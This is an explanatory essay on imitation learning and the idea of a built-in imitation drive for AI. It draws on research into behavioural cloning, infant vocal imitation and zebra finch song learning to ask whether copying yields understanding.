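# Imitation as a built-in drive in machine learning, and the risks of imitating without understanding

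## What it would mean to build in a drive to imitate

An imitation drive, in machine learning, is a standing motivation to copy others that a designer builds into a learning system. Such a system copies behaviour whether or not it has learned what the behaviour is good for. The idea is inspired by infants, who copy the sounds of the adults around them before speech is much use to them. It belongs to a larger field, imitation learning, in which engineers train a system on the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person, animal or agent that the system copies. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) recounts that the field began with techniques for mimicking people at particular tasks and has since widened to demonstrators that are not human. Much of that work involves no motivation, so the word "drive" doesn't apply to all imitation learning.

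*Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes an unusually direct case for such a drive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The post argues that a goal such as "acquire food" seldom leads an artificial agent to anything as elaborate as what people do. It proposes rewarding agents for imitating one another, as well as for meeting basic needs, so that complicated survival strategies build up over time. The post models this on babies, who don't know how speech will benefit them years later but hear adults talking a lot and find that talking back feels good. It explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees in the same terms. It argues that evolution had little time to improve an already refined brain, and so more likely strengthened the link between two existing systems, social behaviour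 and the dopamine system (dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that takes part in learning from reward).

One of the two objections beneath the post is a request for a source for the claim that human dopamine systems reward imitation more strongly than those of chimpanzees. The post gives none, only an argument from evolutionary time that would fit almost any small change with large effects. This weakens the proposal only to a limited extent, because an engineer could try rewarding machines for imitation even if the claim were false.

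The other objection is harder to dismiss. Imitation is mostly a way for humans to copy skills from one another, and AI systems may not need it because they can copy software directly. Part of the post's case is that future hardware will favour many agents running in parallel and learning from each other. The objection looks strong against that part, because if one agent has learned something useful, its operator can duplicate the file. It is much weaker when the demonstrator is a person. Nobody can copy a cook's skill as a file, and the post does mention access to existing human knowledge as a reason for computers to imitate.

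The post says machine learning lags severely in natural language because machines learn directly from an environment, whereas humans learn from each other. Language models have since closed much of that gap by imitating people, but nobody had to reward them for imitating, which is a complication neither commenter raised.

### What a reward does

For example, suppose an adult stands at a lit stove and says "hot!" A learner, either a child or a household robot with a camera and microphone, later stands at the stove and says "hot!" too.

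The learner's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action in a given situation. The rule can be probabilistic. At the stove, it might give "hot!" a probability of 0.6, silence 0.3 and some other noise 0.1. A *reward function* is a fixed rule that scores what happens to the learner and so determines which behaviour training strengthens. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to get more reward. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop. The learner observes a situation and draws an action from its policy, the environment moves to a new situation and yields a number (the reward), and the loop starts again. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of these rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. The reward function only scores actions, so the learner has to happen to produce something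 like "hot!" before any reward can strengthen it.

An *imitation reward* is a term in the reward function that rewards the learner for resembling another's behaviour. The imitation drive is the motivation that results when a designer or evolution has built in that term from the start. The reward function can also include other terms, such as one for food or one for not getting burned. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay on what AI research might still learn from the brain, argues that researchers have substantially mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive learning. The essay suggests that evolution gave the brain many highly specific signals for this purpose. If so, a reward for copying could be one of them.

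### Three routes to the same word

The learner at the stove may say "hot!" because its training made it predict what the adult would say, because it is rewarded for copying, or because copying helps it get something else. Someone who only watched it could not tell which.

Prediction needs no reward. In *behavioural cloning*, a trainer records what the demonstrator did in each situation and then adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to those same actions. For every recorded pair of situation and action, the policy incurs a cost, or loss:

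−log p(action given situation)

Here p is the probability that the policy gave to what the demonstrator did. If the policy gave "hot!" a probability of 0.01 and the adult said "hot!", the loss is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.9 about 0.1. Training lowers the average loss. If the adult says "hot!" on nine of ten visits to the stove and "careful" on the tenth, the average loss is lowest when the policy gives "hot!" a probability of 0.9 and "careful" 0.1. A policy that ruled out "careful" would have an infinite loss on the tenth visit. So the learner picks up the adult's habits, including slips, in the proportions in which they occur. In the standard setting that Yang and colleagues describe, it does this from a fixed set of demonstrations, without knowing the reward function.

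Predicting the next word of a text is a case of the same thing. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one; *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats text modelling formally as a special case of imitation learning in just this way. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) makes the match exact: behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss is equivalent to the standard objective for training a language model on text. A *base model*, which is a language model with that training and no other, is therefore a behavioural clone of the people who wrote its text. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, counts this against such models. As Dwarkesh Patel summarises him in *thoughts on sutton*, they build a model of what a human would say next and not of how the world changes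 in response to actions. At the stove, that would be the difference between knowing what the adult says and knowing what the plate does to a hand. (Patel himself goes on to disagree with parts of Sutton's case.)

If every recording shows a lit stove, training never penalises saying "hot!" at a cold one, and a policy that goes by the look of the appliance will say it. The cloned learner's response to a radiator depends on how its network generalises, and it may well stay silent, because a radiator does not look much like a stove. More recordings can change both results. If they include the adult standing silent at a cold stove, training with the same loss pushes the policy to tell cold stoves from lit ones, provided the camera picks up some difference, such as a glowing ring.

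A learner with an imitation reward instead tries out noises and gets more reward for those closer to the adult's, so it drifts towards "hot!" When it then says the word depends on what the designer chose to compare. If the reward function compares only sounds, "hot!" brings as much reward at a cold stove as at a lit one, so the learner has no reason to stop saying it there, and it will say it at the radiator too. If the reward function also compares situations, so that speaking where the adult would keep quiet brings less reward, the learner can come to drop the word at a cold stove, but again only if something in its experience shows what the adult does there.

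Or the learner may copy as a way to get something else it wants. Perhaps shouting "hot!" brings the adult running, and the learner likes company. It will then keep shouting at a cold stove for as long as somebody comes. If it instead wants to keep a younger sibling from touching things that burn, a false alarm doesn't help, and it has a reason to try the word at a hot radiator. Neither learner has a built-in drive to imitate, and each copies only while copying serves its other goal.

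### Wanting to copy

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, distinguishes predicting a demonstrator from wanting to be like one. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, and observing that the next letter is "a" trains it to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing in a human brain works that way. When a child hears "hot!", her brain can learn to predict the sound, but saying it takes motor commands to her own mouth, and the prediction doesn't translate straightforwardly into those commands. According to Byrnes, she also needs motivation to speak. People imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire always comes ultimately from reward signals.

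Part of his evidence is that people often do not want to imitate. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. Similarly, a child might refuse to pick up "hot!" from an uncle she cannot stand. Behavioural cloning has no counterpart to this, because the uncle's words count toward the average loss in the same way as anyone else's. A base model may learn to tell speakers apart, but it will still predict the despised speaker's words as accurately as it can.

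A person can want to imitate someone as a means to get something else or out of a desire to fit in, and another of Byrnes's examples shows the difference. Ahmed stands in a queue and after a few minutes gets ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns from this that the queue leads to ice cream, and she copies him only as a means, joining the queue if she already wants some. Most people, Byrnes holds, are also intrinsically motivated to fit in, so watching Ahmed nudges their sense of what one ought to do as well as their knowledge of what happens.

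Only that second sort of wanting resembles an imitation drive, and only loosely. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes reserves "innate drive" for built-in brain circuits that produce reward signals, and "desire" for a learned concept that seems good because it was active just before a reward. On that scheme, a child learns to want to say "hot!" and to talk like her mother through the rewards those circuits produce, and the desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. The circuits he proposes need not reward resemblance itself. *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* treats mirroring and deference as consequences of liking or admiring someone, and proposes an innate drive to feel liked and admired in turn.

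The forum proposal would reward agents for imitating each other but doesn't specify whom they should copy. In Byrnes's account of human social drives, an innate setting for friend or enemy determines whether another person's pleasure feels good or bad. An imitation reward modelled on people would presumably need a similar switch, or the learner will copy everyone indiscriminately.

Two parts of Byrnes's case deserve caution. The first is his claim that human copying *always* goes back to reward. This is a claim about how the brain works, but he supports it with everyday examples rather than an experiment. The second is how much present language models rely on imitation, since developers train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, after the base model is finished. Byrnes, who draws pessimistic conclusions about the safety of future AI, attributes 99% of these models' competence to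 imitation. He illustrates this with numbers he admits are guesses. A model might produce a correct answer to a hard proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pre-training then supplies 47 of roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95%. The remaining factors are the ones a user would notice, since they turn a model that almost never finds the proof into one that finds it nearly a third of the time. Byrnes adds that models may generalise in unhuman ways, that their training text includes fiction and data dumps as well as ordinary human behaviour, and that his rule of thumb could stop holding if reinforcement learning grows enough.

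### What counts as understanding

None of this settles whether the learner at the stove understands what it has copied. "Understanding" can include inner experience, which no test of the learner's cooking could check. A more modest definition ties understanding to three abilities: using what one has copied correctly in new cases, dropping it when it does not serve its purpose, and recognising when one lacks the knowledge behind it.

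A learner that has heard "hot!" only at stoves, and says it at a radiator that is on, has applied the word correctly to a new case. A cold stove tests whether it can also withhold the word. Both tests are needed, because a learner rewarded just for making the sound will say "hot!" at everything, which is right at the hot radiator and wrong at the cold stove. A learner that speaks only at lit stoves will pass the cold stove test but fail at the radiator. The tests should track the word's purpose as a warning, which can differ from the learner's own purpose. A child who shouts "hot!" at a cold stove to bring her father running still understands the warning, so an observer needs to know what a learner is trying to do before concluding that it doesn't understand the word.

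The remaining ability is recognising when the adult had information that the robot lacks. Suppose a radiator looks the same on or off. The adult who said "hot!" may have felt the warmth, but the robot has only a picture. A robot that recognised the difference would hold a sensor near the metal, ask, or say that it could not tell. A robot that had only learned to copy an adult who always knew would tend to speak with the adult's confidence, even without the adult's evidence.

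How a learner came to copy does not determine how well it does on these tests. A child with a strong urge to copy may call everything hot for weeks, while a clone trained on recordings of enough stoves, kettles and irons may do rather well. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) makes the boldest theoretical claim for prediction. It proposes to base agency on imitation and treats the pursuit of reward as one of many patterns an agent can pick up. Its idealised agent weighs every explanation of events that a computer program could generate, favouring shorter ones, and uses the same predictions to forecast what comes next and to act when its turn arrives. Ortega's example is a cook's apprentice who sometimes watches the chef make the next move and sometimes has to make it herself, without knowing in advance which it will be. Because she uses one rule for both, what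 she sees shapes what she does. Ortega argues that the expected number of times such an agent departs badly from what the chef would have done is finite, and that what remains is a compact rule that works on dishes nobody demonstrated.

No real machine could run this agent, since it considers all possible programs. Ortega also names conditions under which a learner fails to transfer what it has watched to what it does. One is that demonstrations come mostly from easy cases while the learner has to act mostly in hard ones, so the demonstrations do not constrain it in the hard cases. The stove example meets this condition because the adult speaks up only at lit stoves, leaving the learner to work out for itself what to do at cold ones.

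Ortega also warns against a learner that treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose a learner is unsure whether people say "hot!" at every stove or only at lit ones. Standing at a cold stove, it happens to say "hot!" If it counts its own utterance as data, it becomes more confident in the first explanation, which is wrong, even though it has learned nothing new. Under Ortega's rule, it may count only what it observes after acting, such as the plate turning out to be cool.

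## How young children copy speech, and why

The case for an imitation drive relies on a claim about how infants copy speech, which Richard Sutton disputes. Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton*, an interview he published in September 2025, that children learn at first by imitation. Sutton answered, "No, of course not." Patel was thinking of babies who try to sound like their mother and later say her words without understanding them. When Sutton looks at babies, he sees them waving their hands, moving their eyes and trying things out.

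Part of this disagreement is about the word "imitation". Sutton means supervised learning, in which the learner gets examples of the right action, as in behavioural cloning. A baby gets no such examples. She hears "hot!", but no one shows her the movements of breath, tongue and lips that produce it, which is also Byrnes's point about motor commands. Sutton accepts that infants "may want to create the same sounds", and objects only that the movements have no targets. This concession matters because a baby who wants to match a sound, and finds the movements by trial and error, is doing reinforcement learning with an imitation reward. So Sutton's argument counts against the idea that babies learn by behavioural cloning, but not against the idea that they have a drive to imitate.

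He also claims that psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and process the meat safely, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but he regards it as "a small thing" on top of the kinds of learning that humans share with squirrels.

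In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel accepts that people do not learn their culture by literally predicting the next token. But he argues that imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) lie on a continuum, because imitation learning is "just short horizon RL". The learner guesses one token, receives a reward based on how good the guess was, and the episode ends.

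In the stove example, suppose the adult says "hot!" and the learner gets one point for saying the same word. If its policy gives "hot!" a probability p, its expected reward is p. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, on average, in the direction that raises p, while behavioural cloning adjusts it in the direction that raises log p. These directions are the same, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, but the average reinforcement learning update is smaller by a factor of p. At p = 0.01 it is a hundred times smaller, because the learner says "hot!" on only one try in a hundred and gets no points on the rest.

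The two methods can also produce different behavior. With the adult who says "careful" one time in ten, cloning reproduces the mix. A learner rewarded for matches does best by always saying "hot!", which matches 90% of the time, against 82% if it mixes its words as the adult does. Patel's wording would also fit a reward based on the learner's probabilities, which could remove the difference. But someone would have to be able to read those probabilities, and a parent can respond only to the sound the child makes.

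### Do newborns copy?

If infants have a built-in tendency to copy, it might show at birth. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied a hand movement and facial gestures, such as sticking out the tongue. This was surprising because a baby has never seen her own face, so to copy a facial gesture she has to relate a movement she sees to one she can only feel.

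Babies poke out their tongues even when nobody is showing them a tongue, and perhaps more when they see something interesting. To demonstrate imitation, an experimenter therefore has to show that babies do it more after seeing a tongue than after seeing anything else. Suppose babies poke out their tongues five times a minute when they see a tongue, three times when they see an open mouth, and five times when they see a smile. An experimenter who compared only the tongue with the open mouth would report imitation, but the babies weren't imitating, because they did it just as often when they saw a smile.

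Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran this check on a large scale. They showed 106 infants eleven displays, nine social and two non-social, at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. The infants' behaviour did not depend on what they saw. The team could reproduce the apparent imitation of earlier studies, but it disappeared with the extra controls in place. Most importantly for speech, the null result covers vocalisations as well as faces and hands, as Heyes (2016) notes in *Imitation*, a commentary on the study.

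Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, replied that eleven design flaws had led the study to underestimate what infants can do. They also reanalysed its raw data and found what they call strong evidence that the babies imitated tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that reanalysis post hoc and statistically liberal. It also found that newborns' imitation scores did not predict early social behaviour, though one might expect them to if newborn imitation were the foundation of social life.

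Jacqueline Davis and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of the published experiments found an overall effect in favour of newborn imitation, but results varied considerably between studies, and this variation was associated with which researchers had run them. Some laboratories may know how to bring the behaviour out, or some may have more freedom than others in how they score and analyse it.

The dispute matters less here than its length suggests. Even the reanalysis by Meltzoff and colleagues found evidence for only one gesture, which babies often make unprompted, so it offers little support for a theory of speech. But a null result at nine weeks cannot show that a tendency is not inborn, because inborn traits can appear months after birth, as teeth do. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Oostenbroek's team thought imitation probably emerges from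 around six months, close to what Jean Piaget originally proposed.

### Matching vowels

The evidence about sounds is better, and some of it falls within the six months that Sutton asked Patel about. *Vocal Learning in Infants* (Kuhl and Meltzoff, 1995) describes an experiment, published in full in 1996, with 72 infants aged 12, 16 or 20 weeks. Each infant watched a life-size video of a woman saying one of three vowels, roughly "ah", "ee" or "oo", once every five seconds. The infant heard the same vowel for five minutes on each of three days. The researchers kept 224 of the infants' sounds that were long and resonant enough to count as vowel-like, and a transcriber sorted them into the same three groups. A second listener rescored 30% of them and reached 92% reliability.

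Infants who heard "ah" made more ah-like sounds than infants who heard the other vowels, and the same held for "ee" and "oo". When a live mother and her baby make similar sounds, it's often hard to tell who is copying whom. These infants heard the vowels on video, so the speaker could not have been copying them.

Kuhl and Meltzoff also found that the infants' three groups of vowels moved further apart acoustically between 12 and 20 weeks. They suggest that infants store the sound patterns of the language around them and use these as targets. When infants coo, they hear what their own mouth movements produce and can gradually bring the sounds closer to the target. This is very nearly the process Sutton describes in his concession, in which the target is a sound and the baby has to find the movements. But an infant's vocal tract is also growing, and Kuhl and Meltzoff agree that anatomy must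 account for part of the change.

The effect rests on few sounds, about three per infant over fifteen minutes of listening. Oller, Ramsay and colleagues (2021) point out in *Protophones, the precursors to speech, dominate the human infant vocal landscape* that experiments of this kind show only that a model can steer infants towards sounds they already make. None shows an infant in the first year picking up a new sound by imitation. That restriction seems fair, but a reward can only steer sounds that already occur, so one would expect early copying to look like a change in how often infants make familiar sounds.

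### Most babble is not copying

Experiments can show that infants are able to match a sound, but counts of how often they do so are low. Long, Oller and Bowman (2019), in *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation*, examined 36 laboratory recordings of six infants with their parents, made at around 3, 6 and 10 months. Of 6,474 utterances, 299 (under 5%) showed any degree of imitation. Many of these were marginal, and the team judged 60 of the 108 they chose for a listening test to be low in imitativeness.

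In *Social and endogenous infant vocalizations*, Long, Bowman and colleagues (2020) asked more generally how often infants direct their sounds to someone. They used recordings from the same laboratory, again 36 sessions with six infants at the same ages, and coded 6,657 speech-like sounds, leaving out cries, laughs and burps. Coders used gaze, timing and what came before to judge whether the infant was directing each sound to someone. Of the sounds they could judge, about 75% were directed at nobody. The infants were playing with their voices, talking to a toy or making noise for no evident reason.

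The researchers correctly predicted that undirected sounds would outnumber social ones when the parent was busy talking to an interviewer, and the ratio was four to one. They also predicted that social sounds would dominate when parents were trying to engage the baby, but undirected sounds still led by two to one. Coders relied partly on intuition to judge whether a sound was social, and two coders agreed on 79% of the sounds they both scored. A cruder measure produced a similar result. A coder watching with the sound off found that infants were not looking at a person during 72% of their vocalisations.

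Six infants is a small sample, and all lived around Memphis, Tennessee. In *Perspectives on the origin of language*, Long, Ramsay and colleagues (2022) therefore used all-day home recordings of 40 infants between 7.5 and 12 months old. They too found far more solitary vocal play than turn-taking with adults.

Oller and colleagues estimate that infants make about 3,500 speech-like sounds a day through the first year, and conclude that infants are "creators more than copiers". Deaf infants, who cannot be copying what they hear, make such sounds at comparable rates. But they are very late to produce canonical babbling, the well-formed syllables such as "ba" and "da" that typically begin at around seven months. So hearing affects the form of babble, if not its amount. We cannot conclude from the delay that hearing infants learn their syllables by copying, because deaf infants cannot hear their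 own voices either.

"Under 5%" can also make imitation seem too rare to matter. If 5% held across a whole day, about 175 sounds would show some trace of imitation, which is a fair amount of practice. The true figure at home is probably lower, since Long and colleagues report that adults addressed infants about six times as often in the laboratory as at home. These counts cover only immediate copying. A baby who hears a sound at breakfast and practices it alone in her cot that evening would count as playing. This leaves a gap in the case against imitation, because Kuhl and Meltzoff propose that infants store a sound they hear and try to match it later.

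Babies make thousands of sounds that aren't replies to anyone. These counts rule out the idea that babies talk mostly because replying feels good, which is roughly the assumption in the LessWrong post about imitative agents.

### What a reply can change

When adults respond to an infant's babbling, they affect the sounds the infant makes next. Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, asked mothers to model vocal sounds for their 9.5-month-old infants. Some mothers spoke just after their infant babbled, while others spoke at times unrelated to what the infant was doing. Only infants in the first group quickly restructured their babbling to include sound patterns from their mothers' speech.

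Both groups heard speech, so exposure alone does not explain the result. The timing of replies also mattered, which counts against any account in which infants simply absorb and reproduce what they hear. But the infants did take up patterns from what their mothers said, which counts against Sutton's view that nothing like imitation is going on. A reply seems to work partly as a model to copy and partly as a consequence of the infant's own vocalizing, and the experiment cannot cleanly separate these two effects.

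Polka, Masapollo and Menard (2014), in *Who's Talking Now?*, cite evidence that smiles and touches, which give infants no sound to copy, can also bring out more advanced babbling. They argue that young infants cannot yet reliably recognise the same vowel in their own high voice and in an adult's, so infants depend on caregivers' reactions, including imitation, to find out which of their own sounds belong to the language.

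If that is right, parents do much of the copying that teaches infants to speak. Long and colleagues note that mothers imitate infants far more than infants imitate mothers, although even mothers copy only a small minority of the sounds. Infants make most of their sounds in solitary play, but in the home recordings, canonical syllables, the most speech-like forms, made up a larger share of their sounds during turn-taking than during vocal play. The recordings can't show whether turn-taking leads to more speech-like sounds, because adults may also be readier to reply to a baby who sounds as if she is talking.

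### Repeating words

Patel's other claim, that children say words before they understand them, looks wrong on average, or at least too simple. Children tend to say their first words around their first birthday, and by then, according to Swingley's handbook chapter on early language, they have learned a good deal about what many words mean. A child who says "hot!" at thirteen months may have connected the word with stoves, cups and alarmed adults for some time.

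He is right about some phrases, though. Warlaumont (2020) describes infants who say "what's this?" as a single unit, without yet using the words separately or combining them with others. Whether they understand the phrase depends on the test. A child who holds up a spoon, a shoe and a beetle in turn and says "what's this?" has used it correctly in new cases. She would still fail in a situation that called for "what's that?" or "where's this?", because she has not yet learned to use the words separately.

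In 1964 the psycholinguist Susan Ervin-Tripp examined whether toddlers get their grammar by copying. She compared their spontaneous imitations with what they said freely at the same age. If copying were advancing their grammar, the imitations should have been more advanced than the free speech, but they were not. To take an invented example, a child who says "doggie go" unprompted is likely to shorten "the doggie is going" to "doggie go" as well, copying only as much of the sentence as her own grammar can already handle.

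This is good evidence against a simple copying theory of grammar, but immediate repetition is only one way to copy. Averages can also mislead, because children differ in how much they imitate. In 1974, Lois Bloom, Lois Hood and Patsy Lightbown found that some of the children they followed imitated often and others hardly at all, yet all of them were learning to talk. Frequent imitation is therefore not necessary for language. The children who did imitate tended to repeat words and structures they were still learning, rather than ones they had mastered or ones far beyond them.

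That selectivity is evidence against an urge to copy whatever is around. It would fit a progress drive, which rewards a child for improving her own predictions, since she can improve most on words she half knows. It would also fit a child who simply repeats a word to remember it.

Some children repeat whole phrases far more than others do. Echolalia, the repetition of heard speech either immediately or hours or days later, is common in autistic children. Clinicians long treated it as meaningless. In 1981, Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan studied immediate echoes by autistic children, noting where the child was looking, what she did and how she said the words. They found that children used many of the echoes to take a turn in conversation, say yes or ask for things. Some echoes seemed to help the child direct her own actions, and others had no evident purpose.

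For example, an adult asks "do you want juice?" and the child answers "do you want juice?" while reaching for the cup. The reply works as a request, even though its grammar is wrong. If she says it the next day at a closed fridge, she has applied the phrase to a new situation. An observer has to infer her purpose and could see purpose where there is none, but reaching for a cup is fairly hard to misread. Echolalia is therefore a poor example of copying without any understanding, since the child may know what the phrase gets her even if she doesn't know what "you" refers to.

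### Why copy at all?

These counts don't show what motivates a child to copy. Psychologists have offered several explanations, and a designer would build a different system depending on which is true.

The simplest explanation is that the tendency is inborn. Meltzoff and Moore (1997) give the most developed version of this view. They propose that infants can tell which part of their own body corresponds to the part an adult is moving. Through "body babbling", or making movements at random, infants learn which movements lead to which positions. They then compare the position they see with the one they feel and reduce the difference. If this is right, copying should appear early and without reward, and should not depend much on whom the infant is copying. *Early Imitation Within a Functional Framework* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1992) reports that infants of six weeks and of two to three months copied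 both their mother's face and a stranger's. However, the younger of these infants are within the age range where Oostenbroek's team found no evidence of copying.

This account mainly concerns the ability to imitate. To match a face, an infant needs a way of knowing what matches and a motive to try. An engineer who writes an imitation reward supplies only the motive. A baby could be born with a motive to imitate and still have to learn everything about how to satisfy it, in which case the experiments on newborns would not detect it.

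O. Hobart Mowrer, a mid-twentieth-century American psychologist who also worked with talking birds, thought the motive to imitate was learned. In his account, a mother talks while she feeds and comforts her baby, so the baby comes to find her sounds pleasant. When the baby happens to make a similar sound, the baby enjoys hearing it and makes it again. The child thus acquires something like a reward for imitation that was not built in. If Mowrer was right, infants should practice sounds alone, without needing a reply, and should prefer to match people who care for them.

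Infants do practise sounds alone, but deaf infants vocalise about as much as hearing ones, so the pleasure of hearing a mother-like sound can't be what drives most of this practice. That pleasure might still influence which sounds a hearing infant repeats. The finding that infants copied strangers as readily as mothers doesn't clearly contradict Mowrer, because it concerned faces rather than voices, and a pleasant association with one voice could spread to similar voices.

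In 1964, the behavioural psychologists Donald Baer and James Sherman tested a different account, in which a child whom others have rewarded for copying several things comes to copy in general, and resemblance itself becomes rewarding. The account predicts that unrewarded copying will last only while some other copying is rewarded. In the experiment, a talking puppet praised young children when they copied some of its actions, such as nodding and saying odd phrases. The puppet also pressed a lever, but never praised anyone for copying that. Some of the children began to press the lever too. When the praise for the other actions stopped, they pressed the lever less, and when the praise came back, they pressed it more again.

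The experiment directly supports that prediction, while most rival explanations lack such support. But these children could already talk and imitate, so it shows how copying can persist, not how it starts. Imitation is also rare at six months, and a parent would have to notice it to reward it. Parents may manage this, because imitation seems to be conspicuous when it occurs. In the study by Long and colleagues, eighteen listeners rated how imitative infants' sounds were and agreed strongly with each other. An adult's own copying may also reward the infant. Hirsh, Stockwell and Walker (2014), in *The Effects of Contingent Caregiver Imitation of Infant Vocalizations*, tested whether infants make a sound more often when a caregiver immediately repeats it, though with only three infants.

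Ina Užgiris argued in 1981 that imitation helps infants learn and lets them take part in an exchange with another person. Meltzoff and Williamson (2010) draw much the same distinction. If children copy to keep up contact, they should copy a responsive partner more, copy things they can already do, and like being copied. The last prediction has decent support. Powell and Spelke (2017), reviewing earlier experiments, report that infants smile more at an adult who imitates them than at one who responds just as promptly but does something else. Infants also help more after a friendly adult has imitated them.

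Infants direct much of their babble at nobody, but this isn't really evidence against the idea that children copy speech to make contact, because most of that babble isn't copying. It is harder to explain why children repeat half-learned words if they copy only for contact, since a word they already knew would work just as well.

Heyes holds that humans learn to imitate rather than being born able to. In her wider theory, an infant who repeatedly sees an action while doing it forms a link between the sight and the movement. She gets that experience when adults copy her, when she watches her own hands and when she looks in mirrors. The theory predicts that infants won't copy an action before they have had this experience, and that they will be better at copying actions they have had the chance to see while doing. The null result with newborns fits, and so does how often mothers imitate infants.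 Sounds should be easy to link to movements, because a baby hears the result every time she coos. So on vowels, Heyes can agree with Kuhl and Meltzoff that a baby's own cooing teaches her which movement makes which sound. But learned links only explain how a child is able to copy, not why she would want to.

These explanations don't exclude each other, and I doubt that the evidence can pick one.

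*Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication* notes that computer models can reproduce infant vocal learning with various combinations of exploration, reward and imitation of adult speech. Because several combinations work, the simulations do not show which one infants use. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) argue that two common explanations, an inborn wish to communicate and a wish for food or comfort, do not account for why children go on to ever harder forms of language. Children can already communicate with simpler forms, and a few words would satisfy a wish for food or comfort.

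### What a designer can take from this

Research gives some support to the idea that children have a drive to imitate speech. Infants a few months old shift their vowels towards ones they hear, older infants pick up patterns from well-timed speech, and many toddlers repeat words they are learning. But the research does not show that children are born with a reward for sounding like others. A designer who builds such a reward into a machine is making a reasonable guess about children, but may be building in something that children learn through feeding, praise and company.

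Infants first produce a great variety of sounds for their own sake, which gives a reward for resemblance something to select from. A system that followed infants closely would also start this way rather than with copying.

The comparison with a base model is looser. A model trained only on text receives just the words, while a child who hears "hot!" also sees the stove, the adult's face and the hand pulling back, and if she says the word herself, somebody may come running or laugh. Live company seems to matter even for learning to hear speech sounds. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, found that American infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when people played and talked with them, but not when they were given recordings of the same kind of speech. Because children have other things to learn from while they repeat words, the fact that they come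 to understand those words doesn't show that a system that repeats words will do so too. Sutton's claim that mimicry builds no model of the world doesn't follow from how infants learn either, since no infant has ever tried to learn from text alone.

Children also imitate selectively. Powell and Spelke report that shortly after their first birthday, infants copy members of their own group more closely than outsiders. The children in Bloom's study chose which words to repeat, and some repeated hardly any. Patel describes the difference between children and language models as one of order: evolution produced an agent that learns from reward and can imitate selectively, while developers of language models began with pure imitation and added reward afterwards. A toddler who copies her sister's "hot!" already wants things and has some experience of what happens when she speaks.

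## How songbirds are rewarded for copying a tutor

Researchers have traced the parts of an imitation drive more closely in the zebra finch, a small songbird, than in any other animal. They can interfere with circuits in the finch's brain to help test whether it likes sounding like its tutor, which they can't do with a human baby and its mother.

Only the males sing. In *Dopamine for performance evaluation*, Vikram Gadagkar (2025) describes how they learn. Between about 20 and 40 days of age, a young male memorises the song of an adult male tutor, often his father. The song is short, with two to seven syllables that the tutor repeats. At first the young bird babbles, with little of this structure. He listens to himself as he practises, and over roughly the next two months his syllables come to resemble the ones he memorised. The song becomes stable at about 90 days, and from then on he sings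 it to females.

Young male songbirds practise even without an audience. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes how a team at Duke University put young males in individual soundproof rooms, where they could practise at will with nobody to praise or answer them.

A male finch that grows up without a tutor still sings, but his syllables are abnormally long and simple. A tutor shapes what he sings, though he has the urge to sing without one. Some of the song's content seems to be inborn too. In 2009 Olga Fehér and colleagues let young finches learn from these isolated males, then let each new generation learn from the last. Within a few generations the songs had drifted back towards normal wild song.

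In 1965 Masakazu Konishi deafened young white-crowned sparrows after they had heard adult song but before they had practised it, and they grew up to sing very abnormal songs. A bird evidently has to hear his own attempts in order to match the song he remembers. Sutton's concession about babies left open this kind of learning.

### Storing the tutor's song

Young finches readily copy the song of an adult they live with, but not one played through a loudspeaker. In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) investigated why by studying juveniles that had never met a tutor. They recorded from a midbrain area with neurons that release dopamine in HVC, a forebrain region that finches need for singing. Of 22 neurons, 18 fired more when an adult male sang in front of the juvenile. Silent males, females and recordings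 did not have this effect.

The team then destroyed the dopamine fibres in HVC. Birds that lost them at 30 days never copied their tutor, though they sang as much as other birds. Birds that lost them at 45 days, when they had already heard enough of the tutor, copied him normally. In another experiment, a drug blocked dopamine receptors in HVC while five juveniles spent an hour and a half with a tutor on each of five days. These birds didn't copy him either. Giving the drug just after the sessions didn't impair copying.

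In the reverse test, the researchers played a song through a loudspeaker while using light to trigger dopamine release in HVC, and the juveniles copied the recording. Juveniles that heard only the recording copied it much less.

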